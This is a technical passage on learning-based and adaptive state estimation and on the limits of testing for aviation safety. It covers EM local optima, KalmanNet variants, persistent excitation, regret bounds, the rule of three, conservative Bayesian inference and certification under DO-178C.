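In this theorem, δ is the chance of an unlucky training record. It does not limit the chance of a large error in flight, because the bound covers only the average error of the finished filter. Tsiamis and colleagues showed how much the training record can matter by simulating the whole procedure 1,000 times for records of various lengths. They compared the ordinary design, which treats the learned model as exact, with a robust design that limits how strongly the filter can amplify errors in the model. The two performed about equally well on average. But when the ordinary design produced a filter in which old errors died out very slowly, its mean squared error reached about 70, while the worst value for the robust design was about 5. Over all the simulations, the robust design's error was never more than 1.64 times the ordinary one's,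 which seems a small increase compared with the reduction in the worst error.

If engineers can measure the whole state directly, they can also learn the noise covariance along with the dynamics. *Joint Identification of Linear Dynamics and Noise Covariance via Distributional Estimation* (2026) proves that this keeps the 1/√N rate for the dynamics. It requires a stable system, noise without heavy tails and a state that stays within fixed limits. (The section on wrong models described how much harder it is to recover Q and R when the state is hidden.)

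### Expectation maximisation

Engineers often fit hidden Markov models and linear state-space models by expectation maximisation (EM). EM starts with a guess at the parameters and repeats two steps. The first uses the current guess to calculate the expected values of the hidden variables, and the second chooses the parameters that best fit the data completed with those values. For a linear Gaussian model, the first step runs a Kalman filter forwards through the record and a related calculation backwards.

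Each round either raises the likelihood of the data or leaves it unchanged. The first step constructs a curve that touches the log-likelihood at the current guess and lies on or below it everywhere else, so moving to the top of that curve can't lower the log-likelihood. However, the method may climb to a local peak that is far from the highest one.

A small example has both kinds of peak. Suppose a sensor has two modes and switches between them with the same unknown probability p each hour. A recorder stores the mode only every two hours. In 18 of 100 two-hour gaps, the mode at the end differs from the one at the start. A separate log of ten one-hour gaps contains one switch.

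If the mode differs across a two-hour gap, the sensor must have switched exactly once. If it is the same, the sensor switched either twice or not at all, and the probability of two switches is p²/[p² + (1 − p)²]. Dividing the expected number of switches by the 210 hours gives the EM update:

p(new) = (19 + 164 p²/[p² + (1 − p)²]) / 210

| Round | p, starting at 0.4 | Log-likelihood | p, starting at 0.6 | Log-likelihood |
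|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | −72.3 | 0.600 | −75.6 |
| 1 | 0.331 | −67.3 | 0.631 | −74.6 |
| 2 | 0.244 | −59.6 | 0.673 | −72.8 |
| 3 | 0.164 | −53.0 | 0.722 | −70.4 |
| Limit | 0.100 | −50.4 | 0.847 | −66.0 |

The likelihood rises at every round from both starting points, but the second run settles on a value that makes the data almost six million times less probable than the first run's value does. The second value describes a sensor that switches modes nearly every hour. Like a sensor that rarely switches, it would usually be in its original mode after two hours. A monitor using the second value would calculate an 85% probability of a switch in the next hour, instead of 10%.

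Running EM from several starting points would solve this problem because the model has only one parameter. A model with dozens can have many peaks, and reaching the same peak repeatedly doesn't prove it is the highest. More data of the wrong kind wouldn't help either. Without the ten hourly records, 0.1 and 0.9 would be equally likely, however many two-hour gaps the recorder stored.

### Filters with a learned gain

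KalmanNet, published in 2022, keeps the Kalman filter's predict-and-correct cycle but uses a neural network to compute the gain. According to *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026), the network has three memory units in place of Q, the predicted covariance and the innovation covariance, and never calculates these matrices explicitly. Training minimises the squared estimation error. A learned gain can respond to patterns in recent data, so it can outperform the ordinary filter when the noise isn't Gaussian or the model is wrong.

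This training does not make the network track the uncertainty of its estimates. *Uncertainty in Data-Driven Kalman Filtering for Partially Known State-Space Models* (2021) shows how to recover a covariance from the gain. In the altitude example from the first section, multiplying the gain of 0.8 by the measurement variance R of 25 m² gives the correct error variance, 20 m². But the calculation assumes that the gain is optimal. If the network outputs 0.8 when the predicted variance is 400 m² instead of 100 m², the formula still gives 20 m², while the actual variance is 32 m². The method also needs at least as many measurements as state components, so it cannot be used for an inertial filter with 15 components that receives a three-coordinate GPS fix.

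*Bayesian KalmanNet* (2023) removes the restriction on the number of measurements by using a network with random weights, so that the spread of its outputs indicates the uncertainty. *Recursive KalmanNet* (Mortada, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the covariance with the Joseph form and trains the network on a score that penalises a covariance that doesn't match the errors. This filter was more accurate than the ordinary Kalman filter and an earlier neural estimator when the measurement noise was not Gaussian. However, a French study of how well the method generalises, also titled *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025), found that the learned covariances did not always represent the actual errors. The estimates stayed accurate when the noise differed from the training noise, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

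The strongest structural guarantee so far comes from Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Schur-Neural KF*. They leave the extended Kalman filter's prediction step alone and let the network adjust two quantities in the update. These are C, the covariance between the state and the measurement, and L, which is the measurement noise's standard deviation in the case of a single sensor. For one state component, the filter then calculates

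S = C²/P⁻ + L²

K = C/S

P = P⁻ − C²/S

These formulas describe a possible pair of correlated Gaussian variables for any C and L the network outputs. Kim and colleagues prove that a measurement therefore never increases the reported variance. A freely learned gain can increase it. If P⁻ and R are both 1 and the network outputs a gain of 3, the Joseph form gives a variance of 13.

They also prove that the correction to the state can't exceed the predicted standard deviation multiplied by the smaller of |innovation|/(2L) and |innovation|/√S. In the altitude example, with an innovation of 12 m, the limit is 10.7 m and the filter moves 9.6 m. But the limit grows with the innovation. It is 179 m for the bad reading that was 200 m too high, so it does little to protect the aircraft from a faulty altimeter.

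None of this makes the reported variance correct. The software only keeps L above 10⁻⁴. If training lowered L to that value in the altitude example and left C at 100 m², the filter would report a standard deviation of 0.1 mm without violating either theorem. In a simulated two-radar tracking problem, though, the structured filter had smaller errors than the alternatives when training data were scarce, and it ran without numerical failures over a wider range of training settings. In a simulated vehicle with sensor faults, it was also the best at using innovations to reject faulty measurements.

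Conformal calibration can correct the size of a learned filter's error region, but it requires the data described in the previous section. Another approach is to bound the worst-case error over a stated set of states. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) considers estimators in which one network maps the state into coordinates where errors decay easily, and a second network maps it back. If the second network never magnifies a difference by more than a factor of 3, the error in the new coordinates is 0.5, and the round trip through both networks is wrong by at most 0.2, then the state error is at most 3 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. According to the paper, guarantees from learning theory usually control the expected error instead. A worst-case bound is more useful for safety, but it no longer applies if the aircraft leaves the set of states that the engineers checked.

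### A neural network as a sensor

Engineers can also confine the neural network to one job, such as finding an aircraft in a camera image, and pass its output to a classical filter. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) analyse this arrangement in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean. In their example, a system for detecting nearby air traffic, the network processes one image at a time and a conventional tracker links the detections across images.

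The filter's guarantees hold only if the network's errors meet the same conditions as any other sensor's, including a zero mean and no correlation over time. Learning theory limits only the average size of the error over images like those in training, so a network can meet that limit and still make systematic errors. Cima and colleagues propose correcting the training data or, where that fails, finding the conditions that cause the errors and handling them separately.

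Correlated errors are probably the bigger danger. Suppose a network misses an aircraft in 5% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about 10⁻¹³. If the network instead misses the aircraft in every image against 5% of backgrounds and in none against the others, its average miss rate is the same, but the probability of ten consecutive misses is 5%. Cima and colleagues expect independent errors when a tiny change in the image would fix the mistake, and persistent errors where training data were sparse or the task is harder. They recommend measuring performance separately in different parts of the operating range. The network's confidence scores also need checking, because modern networks are often not right 70% of the time when they report 70% confidence.

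The paper classifies it as catastrophic for an autonomous aircraft to lose traffic detection without warning while another aircraft is on a collision course, so the safety requirement is severe. The published version omits the worked analysis of the tracker as confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether the tracker comes close to meeting that requirement.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) gives a full calculation for a camera that guides an aircraft to a runway. A network estimates where the runway's four corners appear in the image, and a solver finds the aircraft's position and orientation from them. Four corners give eight coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves two for checking consistency. As in satellite integrity monitoring, the method finds the fault that would shift the estimated position most while disturbing the consistency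 check least, then adds a margin for ordinary noise.

The calculation assumes independent Gaussian errors of one pixel in each coordinate, a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per corner and no more than one faulty corner. The permitted integrity risk is 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the 10⁻⁷ in the section on navigation integrity. In simulation, 2 km from the runway, the protection level along the track exceeded 700 m. The sideways and vertical levels were between 24 and 52 m, compared with a vertical alert limit of 35 m for an LPV-200 approach. Supplying the orientation from another instrument reduced the levels to less than 140 m along the track, about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m vertically. At 1 km, tracking 30 points along the runway instead of four cut the along-track level from over 400 m to under 26 m.

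These levels are proportional to the pixel error, so if the network's real errors are twice its estimates, the levels are half what they should be. The fault rate is even less certain. Satellite operators have years of fault records, but Bruvik and colleagues had none for neural networks and assumed a rate of 10⁻⁴. If the true rate were 10⁻³, two or more corners would be faulty in about six images per million, which alone would use up 60% of the permitted risk. The assumption that corners fail independently is also doubtful. A misidentified runway edge, one of the faults they mention, would displace two corners at once. If the network picked out a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners would agree on the wrong position, much as all the satellites do in a consistent spoofing attack.

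Passing an innovation test doesn't guarantee a safe flight either. Panda (2026) found this in simulations of a drone whose learned navigation policy acts on the filter's estimates (*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*).

### Persistent excitation

A system that adapts in service can learn only from the manoeuvres it happens to make. Suppose an aircraft's roll rate x responds to its ailerons u according to

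dx/dt = a x + b u

and the autopilot always sets u = −0.5x. If a is −2 and b is 4, the roll rate follows dx/dt = −4x. If a is −1 and b is 6, it follows exactly the same equation, so no amount of this data can distinguish the two aircraft. The difference appears when the autopilot changes to u = −x, because the roll rate then decays at 6 per second in one case and 7 in the other.

The persistent excitation condition rules this out. It requires the inputs and states to vary enough in every direction, over every time window of some fixed length, to determine all the parameters. In the roll example, u is always the same multiple of x, so the data vary in only one direction and the condition fails. Small, deliberate aileron movements would restore it, but passengers and pilots may not welcome them, especially in a damaged aircraft.

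Random disturbances can provide the excitation instead. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that in their setting, where noise alone drives the system, the outputs are persistently exciting with high probability after a finite time. Larger noise excites the system more but makes each output less informative, and their bound includes both effects.

### Bounded tracking error and correct parameters

Proofs for adaptive controllers usually show that the aircraft follows its commands, which doesn't require the right parameters. Suppose the roll equation is dx/dt = a x + u with a unknown, and the designer wants x to follow a reference x_m that obeys dx_m/dt = −x_m + r, where r is the pilot's command. The controller keeps an estimate â and sets u = −(â + 1)x + r. Let e = x − x_m be the tracking error and ã = a − â the parameter error. If the controller updates its estimate by

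dâ/dt = γ e x

with γ > 0, then the quantity

V = e²/2 + ã²/(2γ)

changes at the rate dV/dt = −e², so it never rises. V is called a Lyapunov function and plays the role of an energy that can only drain away.

If the tracking error starts at zero and the parameter error at 2, V starts at 2/γ. The tracking error can therefore never exceed 2/√γ, which is 2 for γ = 1 and 0.2 for γ = 100. For bounded commands, the tracking error also goes to zero eventually. But the parameter error need not shrink at all, because convergence of â to the true value requires persistent excitation. If x, x_m and r are all zero, for example, the aircraft tracks perfectly, â does not change, and the parameter error stays at 2 until something disturbs the aircraft.

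The proof leaves out sensor noise, delays and airframe flexing, all of which can make a fast-adapting controller unstable, even though a very large γ seems to improve the bound. A disturbance d in the roll equation changes dV/dt to −e² + e d, so V can rise whenever the error is smaller than the disturbance, and the parameter estimate may slowly drift. Designers commonly stop adaptation when the error is small or keep â within preset limits. With suitable changes of this kind, they can still prove that the error stays bounded, but no longer that it goes to zero.

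### Regret and the worst moment

Regret is the total squared error of a learning filter minus that of a Kalman filter that knew the true model from the start. *Online Learning of the Kalman Filter with Logarithmic Regret* (2020) gave the first proof that regret in predicting sensor outputs can grow as slowly as a power of the logarithm of time. *Online Learning of Kalman Filtering* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly proved that regret after T steps is at most proportional to (ln T)⁴ for a simpler algorithm that adjusts its weights slightly after each reading.

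Like the H-infinity guarantee in the section on wrong models, such a bound limits the total error but only weakly limits the error at any single step. If the constant of proportionality were 1 m², the regret after a million steps would be at most 36,000 m², an average excess of 0.036 m² per step. The same total would allow a single error of about 190 m. The bound also grows with time, so a longer flight could contain a larger error and still satisfy it.

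The guarantees are weaker for estimates of the hidden state. Ye and colleagues prove that any algorithm that uses only the outputs must, on some system, have regret that grows at least in proportion to time. As in the vane example, two systems can produce identical outputs from different states, so no such algorithm can estimate both correctly. The 2020 result avoids this problem when the coordinates of the state are known and only the noise statistics are unknown, which is closer to ordinary navigation.

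Occasional direct measurements of the state also help. The algorithm by Ye and colleagues takes one at a random moment in each block of steps. A million steps in blocks of 1,000 require 1,000 measurements, and the regret grows roughly as √T. An aircraft might get these measurements from a more accurate reference system during trials, but probably not on every flight.

In 2018, NASA said that no method had verified that an adaptive system would converge in time. Finite-sample and regret bounds have since answered part of that objection by relating the amount of data to the remaining error for some linear systems. They still don't provide a useful deadline for a damaged aircraft. In this section's simplest example, the burn-in time for a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ is about 16c′ readings. If c′ were 100, a controller receiving 50 readings a second would need 32 seconds before the guarantee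 applied, but a pilot may have only a few seconds to regain control.

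## Can testing and simulation supply the missing bounds?

Testing alone can show that a failure happens no more than once in several thousand trials, or several hundred thousand with a large fleet, but it cannot show a rate as low as once in a billion flight hours. A test without failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about three divided by the number of independent trials. A filter's successive errors are not independent, so they cannot each count as a trial. Simulation and statistical extrapolation can reach much smaller probabilities with fewer trials, but each needs a further assumption, such as an accurate simulator, a regular tail, or good reasons for confidence before testing began.

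### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This equals 5% when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If p were larger than 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so the record supports p ≤ 3/n with 95% confidence. This result, called the rule of three, does not give a 95% probability that p is below 3/n, because that would require a prior.

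For a risk of 10⁻⁷ per approach, the rule requires 30 million independent approaches without a failure. For 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, it requires three billion hours, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight, or a thousand aircraft 340 years. A single failure raises these requirements by 58%, to 47 million approaches and 4.7 billion hours.

### The infeasibility arguments

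Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Fixing bugs during the test doesn't help enough. A reliability growth model extrapolates from the fall in the failure rate as engineers find and remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once engineers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

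Redundancy looks more promising, but the bound it gives depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the system follows the majority, and each version fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together in about three executions per trillion. At one execution per second, that gives a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without the independence assumption, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

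Engineers can't establish independence by testing either. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, engineers would have a 92% chance of seeing none in a 100-year test. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently. Two navigation filters from separate teams could also fail together if both used the same satellite signals. Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability at this level, with or without redundant software.

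Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion using Bayes' rule. With a prior meant to represent ignorance, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of surviving another thousand, and a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion. A stronger prior helps, but the result then depends mostly on the prior. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, an engineer must essentially have believed the claim beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers might build such a reliable system, but argue that nobody would know it was that reliable until it had been in service for a very long time.

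In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that this message still holds, although faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 100 processors can complete 30 million approaches of 150 seconds in about half a day. The main doubts are then whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the test oracle, the program that decides if each result is correct, can be trusted. They also reject fixed limits such as 10⁻⁴, which other writers had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

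### Why a long recording contains few trials

Suppose a receiver's position error is recorded once a second for 30 million seconds (about 347 days) and never exceeds the alert limit. If the readings were independent, this would support a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per reading of exceeding the limit. But the readings are not independent, because a filter carries part of each error into its next estimate and satellite errors can last for hours, so large errors come in runs.

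If each run of excessive errors lasts 100 seconds on average, there are a hundredth as many runs as bad readings. The probability of seeing none is then about e^(−pn/100), so the bound rises from 3/n to 300/n, or 10⁻⁵. The effective sample size falls from 30 million to 300,000. No one can confirm the 100-second average from the record, because it contains no such runs.

Adding more aircraft helps less than it seems to, because aircraft using the same satellites on the same day share many of their errors. Thirty million approaches in a year of quiet solar activity may provide little evidence about a year with severe solar storms. Software failures can cluster too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an aircraft in turbulence, which puts its control systems under increasing stress. Engineers can count a whole flight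 or a whole storm as one trial, which makes it more plausible that the trials are independent but leaves far fewer of them.

### Rare-event simulation

If engineers trust a simulator, they can use importance sampling, which means simulating failures more often than they would occur and correcting the estimate to compensate. Suppose a simulated error is Gaussian and has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of exceeding a limit of +5.33 standard deviations. Ordinary simulation needs about two billion runs to estimate that probability to within 10%. If engineers shift the Gaussian so that it is centred on the limit, about half the runs exceed it. They then weight each run by the error's original probability density divided by its shifted density, so an error of 5.5 standard deviations counts as 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ of a run. This gives the same precision with about 600 runs.

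Subset simulation divides a rare event into less rare stages. Engineers simulate 1,000 approaches, keep the worst 100, and use Markov chain Monte Carlo to generate 1,000 new approaches at least as bad as the mildest of those. Seven stages, each with a probability of 0.1, reach 10⁻⁷ with about 7,000 runs. The relative error would be about 25% if the runs within each stage were independent, but it is larger in practice because they are correlated.

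Importance sampling and subset simulation can both miss a whole type of failure and still produce an estimate that appears precise. Importance sampling aimed at large positive errors won't find large negative ones, and subset simulation may discard approaches that look normal at an early stage but would have led to a sudden failure.

Neither method corrects an inaccurate simulator. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger than the simulated one, the true probability in this example is 13 times the estimate. The ACAS X campaigns had the same weakness because they simulated billions of hours using a model fitted to millions. A more detailed simulator may be more accurate, but each run takes more computation. Argonne National Laboratory's *A cost-effective method for estimating failure probability in aircraft* describes ordinary Monte Carlo sampling as intractable with computationally intensive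 high-fidelity simulations, and coarser simulations as less accurate.

### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme-value theory uses recorded errors instead of a simulator. For a wide class of distributions, the amount y by which an error exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows

P(error > u + y | error > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. If ξ is negative, errors have a finite maximum. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is positive, the tail is heavier than exponential.

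Suppose 100 out of 100,000 independent errors exceed 6 m, and the fitted scale β is 1 m. The engineers want the error size that is exceeded with probability 10⁻⁷, which is 10,000 times rarer than an error above 6 m. With 100 values above the threshold, the standard error of the shape ξ is about 0.1, so if the estimate is zero, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2.

| Shape ξ | Error exceeded with probability 10⁻⁷ |
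|---|---|
| −0.2 | 10.2 m |
| 0 | 15.2 m |
| 0.2 | 32.5 m |

The same record therefore supports limits that differ by a factor of three. All three limits also depend on the assumption that larger errors have the same causes as errors of 6 m to 10 m. A rare satellite fault that adds 50 m may be absent from the record, and no curve fitted to the other errors would predict it. The navigation error models described earlier also depend on how errors behave beyond the recorded data.

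### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually have some reason to trust a system before testing it, such as careful design or experience with similar products. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this confidence without specifying a full prior distribution. They state only a few probabilities they can justify, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those probabilities gives the least favourable result.

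Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that the fatality rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a larger value p. The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p, where it violates the claim but is as hard as possible to detect. After n miles without a fatality, the confidence in the claim is

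0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

They set p at 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the rate for human drivers in 2013, and ε at a hundredth of that. Reaching 95% confidence then takes 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. If the prior confidence is only 10%, it takes 476 million miles.

For an aircraft approach with p = 10⁻⁷ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the same formula reduces the requirement from 30 million approaches to 7.5 million, which is still far more than a test programme can fly. With 100,000 approaches, an engineer would need a prior confidence of 94.95% to reach 95% afterwards.

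Someone must still justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, an assessor who started from ignorance should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, which is 90% after eight successes. But success here means a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per approach, and confirming that for even one earlier system would take billions of approaches.

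Another objection is that a prior with all its probability at two points is absurdly pessimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, reply that such a prior describes what the evidence fails to rule out, not what the assessor believes. They also show how much unjustified confidence an ordinary prior can add. With a uniform prior on the failure probability, 4,602 successful demands give a 99% probability that the next 46 will succeed. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges (below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴), the same conclusion required 46,861 successful demands. The prior's exact shape within those ranges, which an assessor could rarely justify, had reduced the requirement by nine tenths.

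The method can also give a misleading answer if it assumes independent trials. Salako and Zhao found that when an assessor doubts independence, continued success can eventually *reduce* confidence. For example, suppose an assessor considers three possibilities:

- With probability 90%, failures are independent and occur once in 100 million runs.
- With probability 9%, they are independent and occur once in 10,000 runs.
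- With probability 1%, the system fails half the time in the long run, but in bursts so long that it may work for many billions of runs before the next one.

After a million clean runs, the probability that the system fails only about once in 100 million runs is 99.4%. After a billion clean runs it is 0.8%, because even that system should have failed about ten times, and long bursts have become the best explanation for the lack of failures. An assessor could avoid this result by allowing for an even more reliable system, but would have to justify that belief too.

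Software updates also weaken the evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if a car's first software version has driven the 69 million miles, and the assessor is 99% confident that an update is no worse, the update needs another 19 million. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the first version did.

The method is also useful for Markov models, whose most dangerous transitions may never appear in the data. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses it to estimate the probabilities of catastrophic transitions, which may be as low as 10⁻⁹.

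### Directing tests towards the boundary of failure

Engineers can also need fewer runs if they use earlier results to choose each new one. Suppose a simulated aircraft becomes unstable when one controller setting exceeds an unknown value. Locating that value to within 1% of the setting's range takes about 100 evenly spaced runs, but only seven if each run tests the middle of the remaining interval. With several settings, the boundary between stable and unstable combinations is a surface, which is much harder to find.

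*Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, by He, Lee and Davies, describes 967 runs of an early simulator of NASA's learning flight controller for the modified F-15. The runs used different controller gains, damping and neural-network learning rates. In 569 of them, the aircraft became unstable before the simulation ended at about 20 seconds.

They then fitted an emulator, a statistical model that predicts the simulator's output and runs much faster. To allow for abrupt changes in behaviour, it divides the space of settings into regions and fits a Gaussian process in each. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at nearby points are correlated, so it can interpolate between runs, with more uncertainty farther from them.

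After training on 867 of the runs, the emulator missed 3 of the 62 failures among the other 100 and raised false alarms on 8 of the 38 successes. A separate model fitted to the failed runs predicted the time of failure with an average error of about a third of a second. These predictions are accurate enough to help a designer decide where to look next, but they provide a weak safety bound, because 3 misses in 62 failures are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 12%.

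He and colleagues left bounding the region of failure to future work and did not report how many runs were saved. *Variable-length Functional Output Prediction and Boundary Detection* (He, 2012) develops a way to place new runs near the estimated boundary, which it describes with simple shapes such as planes and spheres.

Even an exact boundary would not give a failure probability. In the tests, 59% of the runs failed, but that figure depends on the settings the researchers chose and does not estimate how often the aircraft would fail in service. Every run also used the same starting altitude, speed and pilot commands. Calculating a failure probability from the boundary would require a distribution of real flight conditions, including the unusual ones, and some assurance that no small region of failure lies between the tested points.

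### Claims that tests can support alone

Tests can establish ordinary accuracy directly. If 59 independent approaches all stay within a 4 m error limit, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of approaches do. Showing at the same confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ takes about 3,000 or 30,000 trials without a failure, which is often feasible. A bound of 10⁻⁷ per approach, and even more so one of 10⁻⁹ per hour, must rest partly on something other than tests, though tests can still expose a bad design or check the assumptions of a proof.

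Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that no single piece of software needs such extreme reliability. Suppose a navigation error is dangerous only if a certain fault occurs and a monitor misses it. If 30,000 independent approaches contain no such fault, its probability is at most 10⁻⁴ per approach, with 95% confidence. If the monitor then detects all of 3,000 deliberately inserted faults, its miss rate is at most 10⁻³, also with 95% confidence. The combined risk is therefore at most 10⁻⁷ per approach, with at least 90% confidence, after 33,000 trials instead of 30 million.

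This calculation assumes that the inserted faults resemble the real ones and that no other kind of fault can cause the same danger. It doesn't require the monitor and the navigation system to fail independently, because the tests measure the monitor's performance when the fault is present.

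## How do aviation regulators accept these methods?

Regulators approve a Kalman filter as part of the equipment that contains it. System safety rules limit how often the equipment may fail dangerously, performance standards specify tests of its accuracy and warnings, and software standards govern how developers check the code. Meeting these requirements does not prove that the filter's noise model is right, so the manufacturer has to justify the model separately. This approach suits a filter with fixed parameters, but software that keeps learning in flight is much harder to approve because nobody can fully specify its behaviour beforehand.

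### Safety targets, performance tests and software checks

The main safety rule for large aeroplane systems is 25.1309. The failure limits in the first section come from the FAA's guidance on this rule. Engineers list the ways a function can fail, classify the consequences, and combine the components' failure rates to check that the total is low enough.

Software has no failure rate in this calculation because testing can't establish one at the required level. Instead, the severity of the failure determines the software's assurance level: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. DO-178C, RTCA's software standard, has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

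Most of these objectives concern whether the code meets its requirements. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the process assumes the requirements are correct and complete. For example, if the requirements for a filter give a gyroscope noise variance that is a quarter of the true one, code that implements that number exactly will satisfy the standard and pass every test derived from the requirements.

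DO-178C includes objectives on the accuracy of algorithms, numerical overflow and worst-case running time, so reviewers should catch a rounding problem like the one in an earlier section that made a covariance matrix asymmetric. But a filter that calculates correctly can still be overconfident if it uses the wrong variance.

Developers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. High coverage reveals little about a Kalman filter, because the code has few branches and a few predict-and-update cycles can run nearly every line, whatever the values of Q and R. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the same problem with neural networks, where a single test case can give 100% coverage.

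The system engineers, who work under a separate standard, ARP4754, must therefore justify the noise variance. They have to show that the requirements are right before the programmers receive them.

### One filter from design to installation

A unit might guide an airliner on approach by combining satellite and inertial measurements in a Kalman filter with fixed Q and R. If the safety assessment classifies an undetected vertical error as hazardous, the software has to meet the objectives for level B, and the unit as a whole has to meet an integrity requirement.

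The accuracy and integrity tests come from a performance standard. Appendix R of DO-229, RTCA's standard for satellite receivers that use correction services such as EGNOS, covers units that tightly integrate satellite and inertial data. In 2020 RTCA published a separate standard, DO-384, for satellite-aided inertial systems.

These units need their own tests because a filter carries past errors forward. An ordinary receiver calculates each position from current measurements, so a tester can insert a satellite error and see at once whether the receiver detects it. In a filter, a slowly growing error can enter the estimate while the innovations stay small, as in the spoofing example. A tester therefore has to insert faults that grow at many rates and follow each one long enough to see whether the warning comes before the position error exceeds its limit.

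The usual calculation for satellite receivers assumes that faults occur no more than once in 10,000 hours and allows the receiver to miss one fault in 1,000, so the risk of a missed fault is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. Simulations can test how often the receiver misses faults, but the fault rate has to come from the satellites' record. The manufacturer must also justify the error models for normal operation, using sensor data and the kinds of overbound described earlier.

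If the unit meets the standard, the FAA can issue a technical standard order authorisation, which covers its design and production. Installing it in an aircraft requires a further approval. That approval matters because the filter's assumptions may fail in a particular installation. For example, measurements from an antenna mounted near a reflecting surface may have larger and more strongly correlated errors than the filter assumes.

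Q and R are part of the approved design. An engineer who wants to change Q must first analyse how the change affects the original safety assessment, then repeat any verification the change invalidates. An adaptive filter may change Q many times in one flight without either step.

### Approving a system that adapts in service

In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) explain that adaptive systems are hard to certify because civil certification assumes that engineers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. Wilkinson and colleagues reached the same view in their study for the FAA, then examined in detail how one adaptive system might satisfy DO-178C.

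Their example was a flight controller that continuously estimates how the aircraft responds, but uses the new parameters only after a trigger, such as a pilot command or a detected failure. Their two main safety requirements were that the parameters stay within ranges that guarantee stability and that the control error shrink to nearly zero in a finite time.

Testing alone cannot establish either requirement. A parameter can take infinitely many values even within a narrow range, and each combination of values gives a slightly different controller. Testers may not know the correct output for a given input, because it depends on what the system has learned so far.

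The system may also converge on a solution that is worse than the best available, or find the best one too late. It may adapt to noise. A controller can become unstable if it adapts too fast, but slowing the adaptation leaves it with poor parameters for longer. An adaptive filter has a similar trade-off. If it estimates the variance of its innovations from the last 20 readings, the estimate has a standard error of 32% even when nothing has changed. Using 2,000 readings reduces the error to 3%, but the filter then takes a hundred times as long to respond fully to a change.

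The researchers went through the DO-178C objectives and noted which would be harder to meet.

| Activity under DO-178C | Added difficulty for the adaptive controller |
|---|---|
| Writing detailed requirements and code | Preserving the stability and convergence properties when behaviour depends on past operation |
| Reviewing use of the computer | Finding the worst-case memory use and running time over all learned parameters |
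| Testing | Choosing cases that represent all learned parameters, and predicting the correct results |
| Measuring structural coverage | Covering every line of code does not cover every set of learned parameters |
| Following coding standards, separating and integrating software | Possibly none |

Their main remedy is to rely less on testing and more on mathematical proof. Engineers would prove stability and convergence for a model of the whole system, turn the proof's assumptions into requirements, and use formal methods (computer-checked mathematical reasoning) to show that the code preserves the proved properties. In flight, software would keep the parameters within their permitted ranges and stop learning when the aircraft's movements provided too little information.

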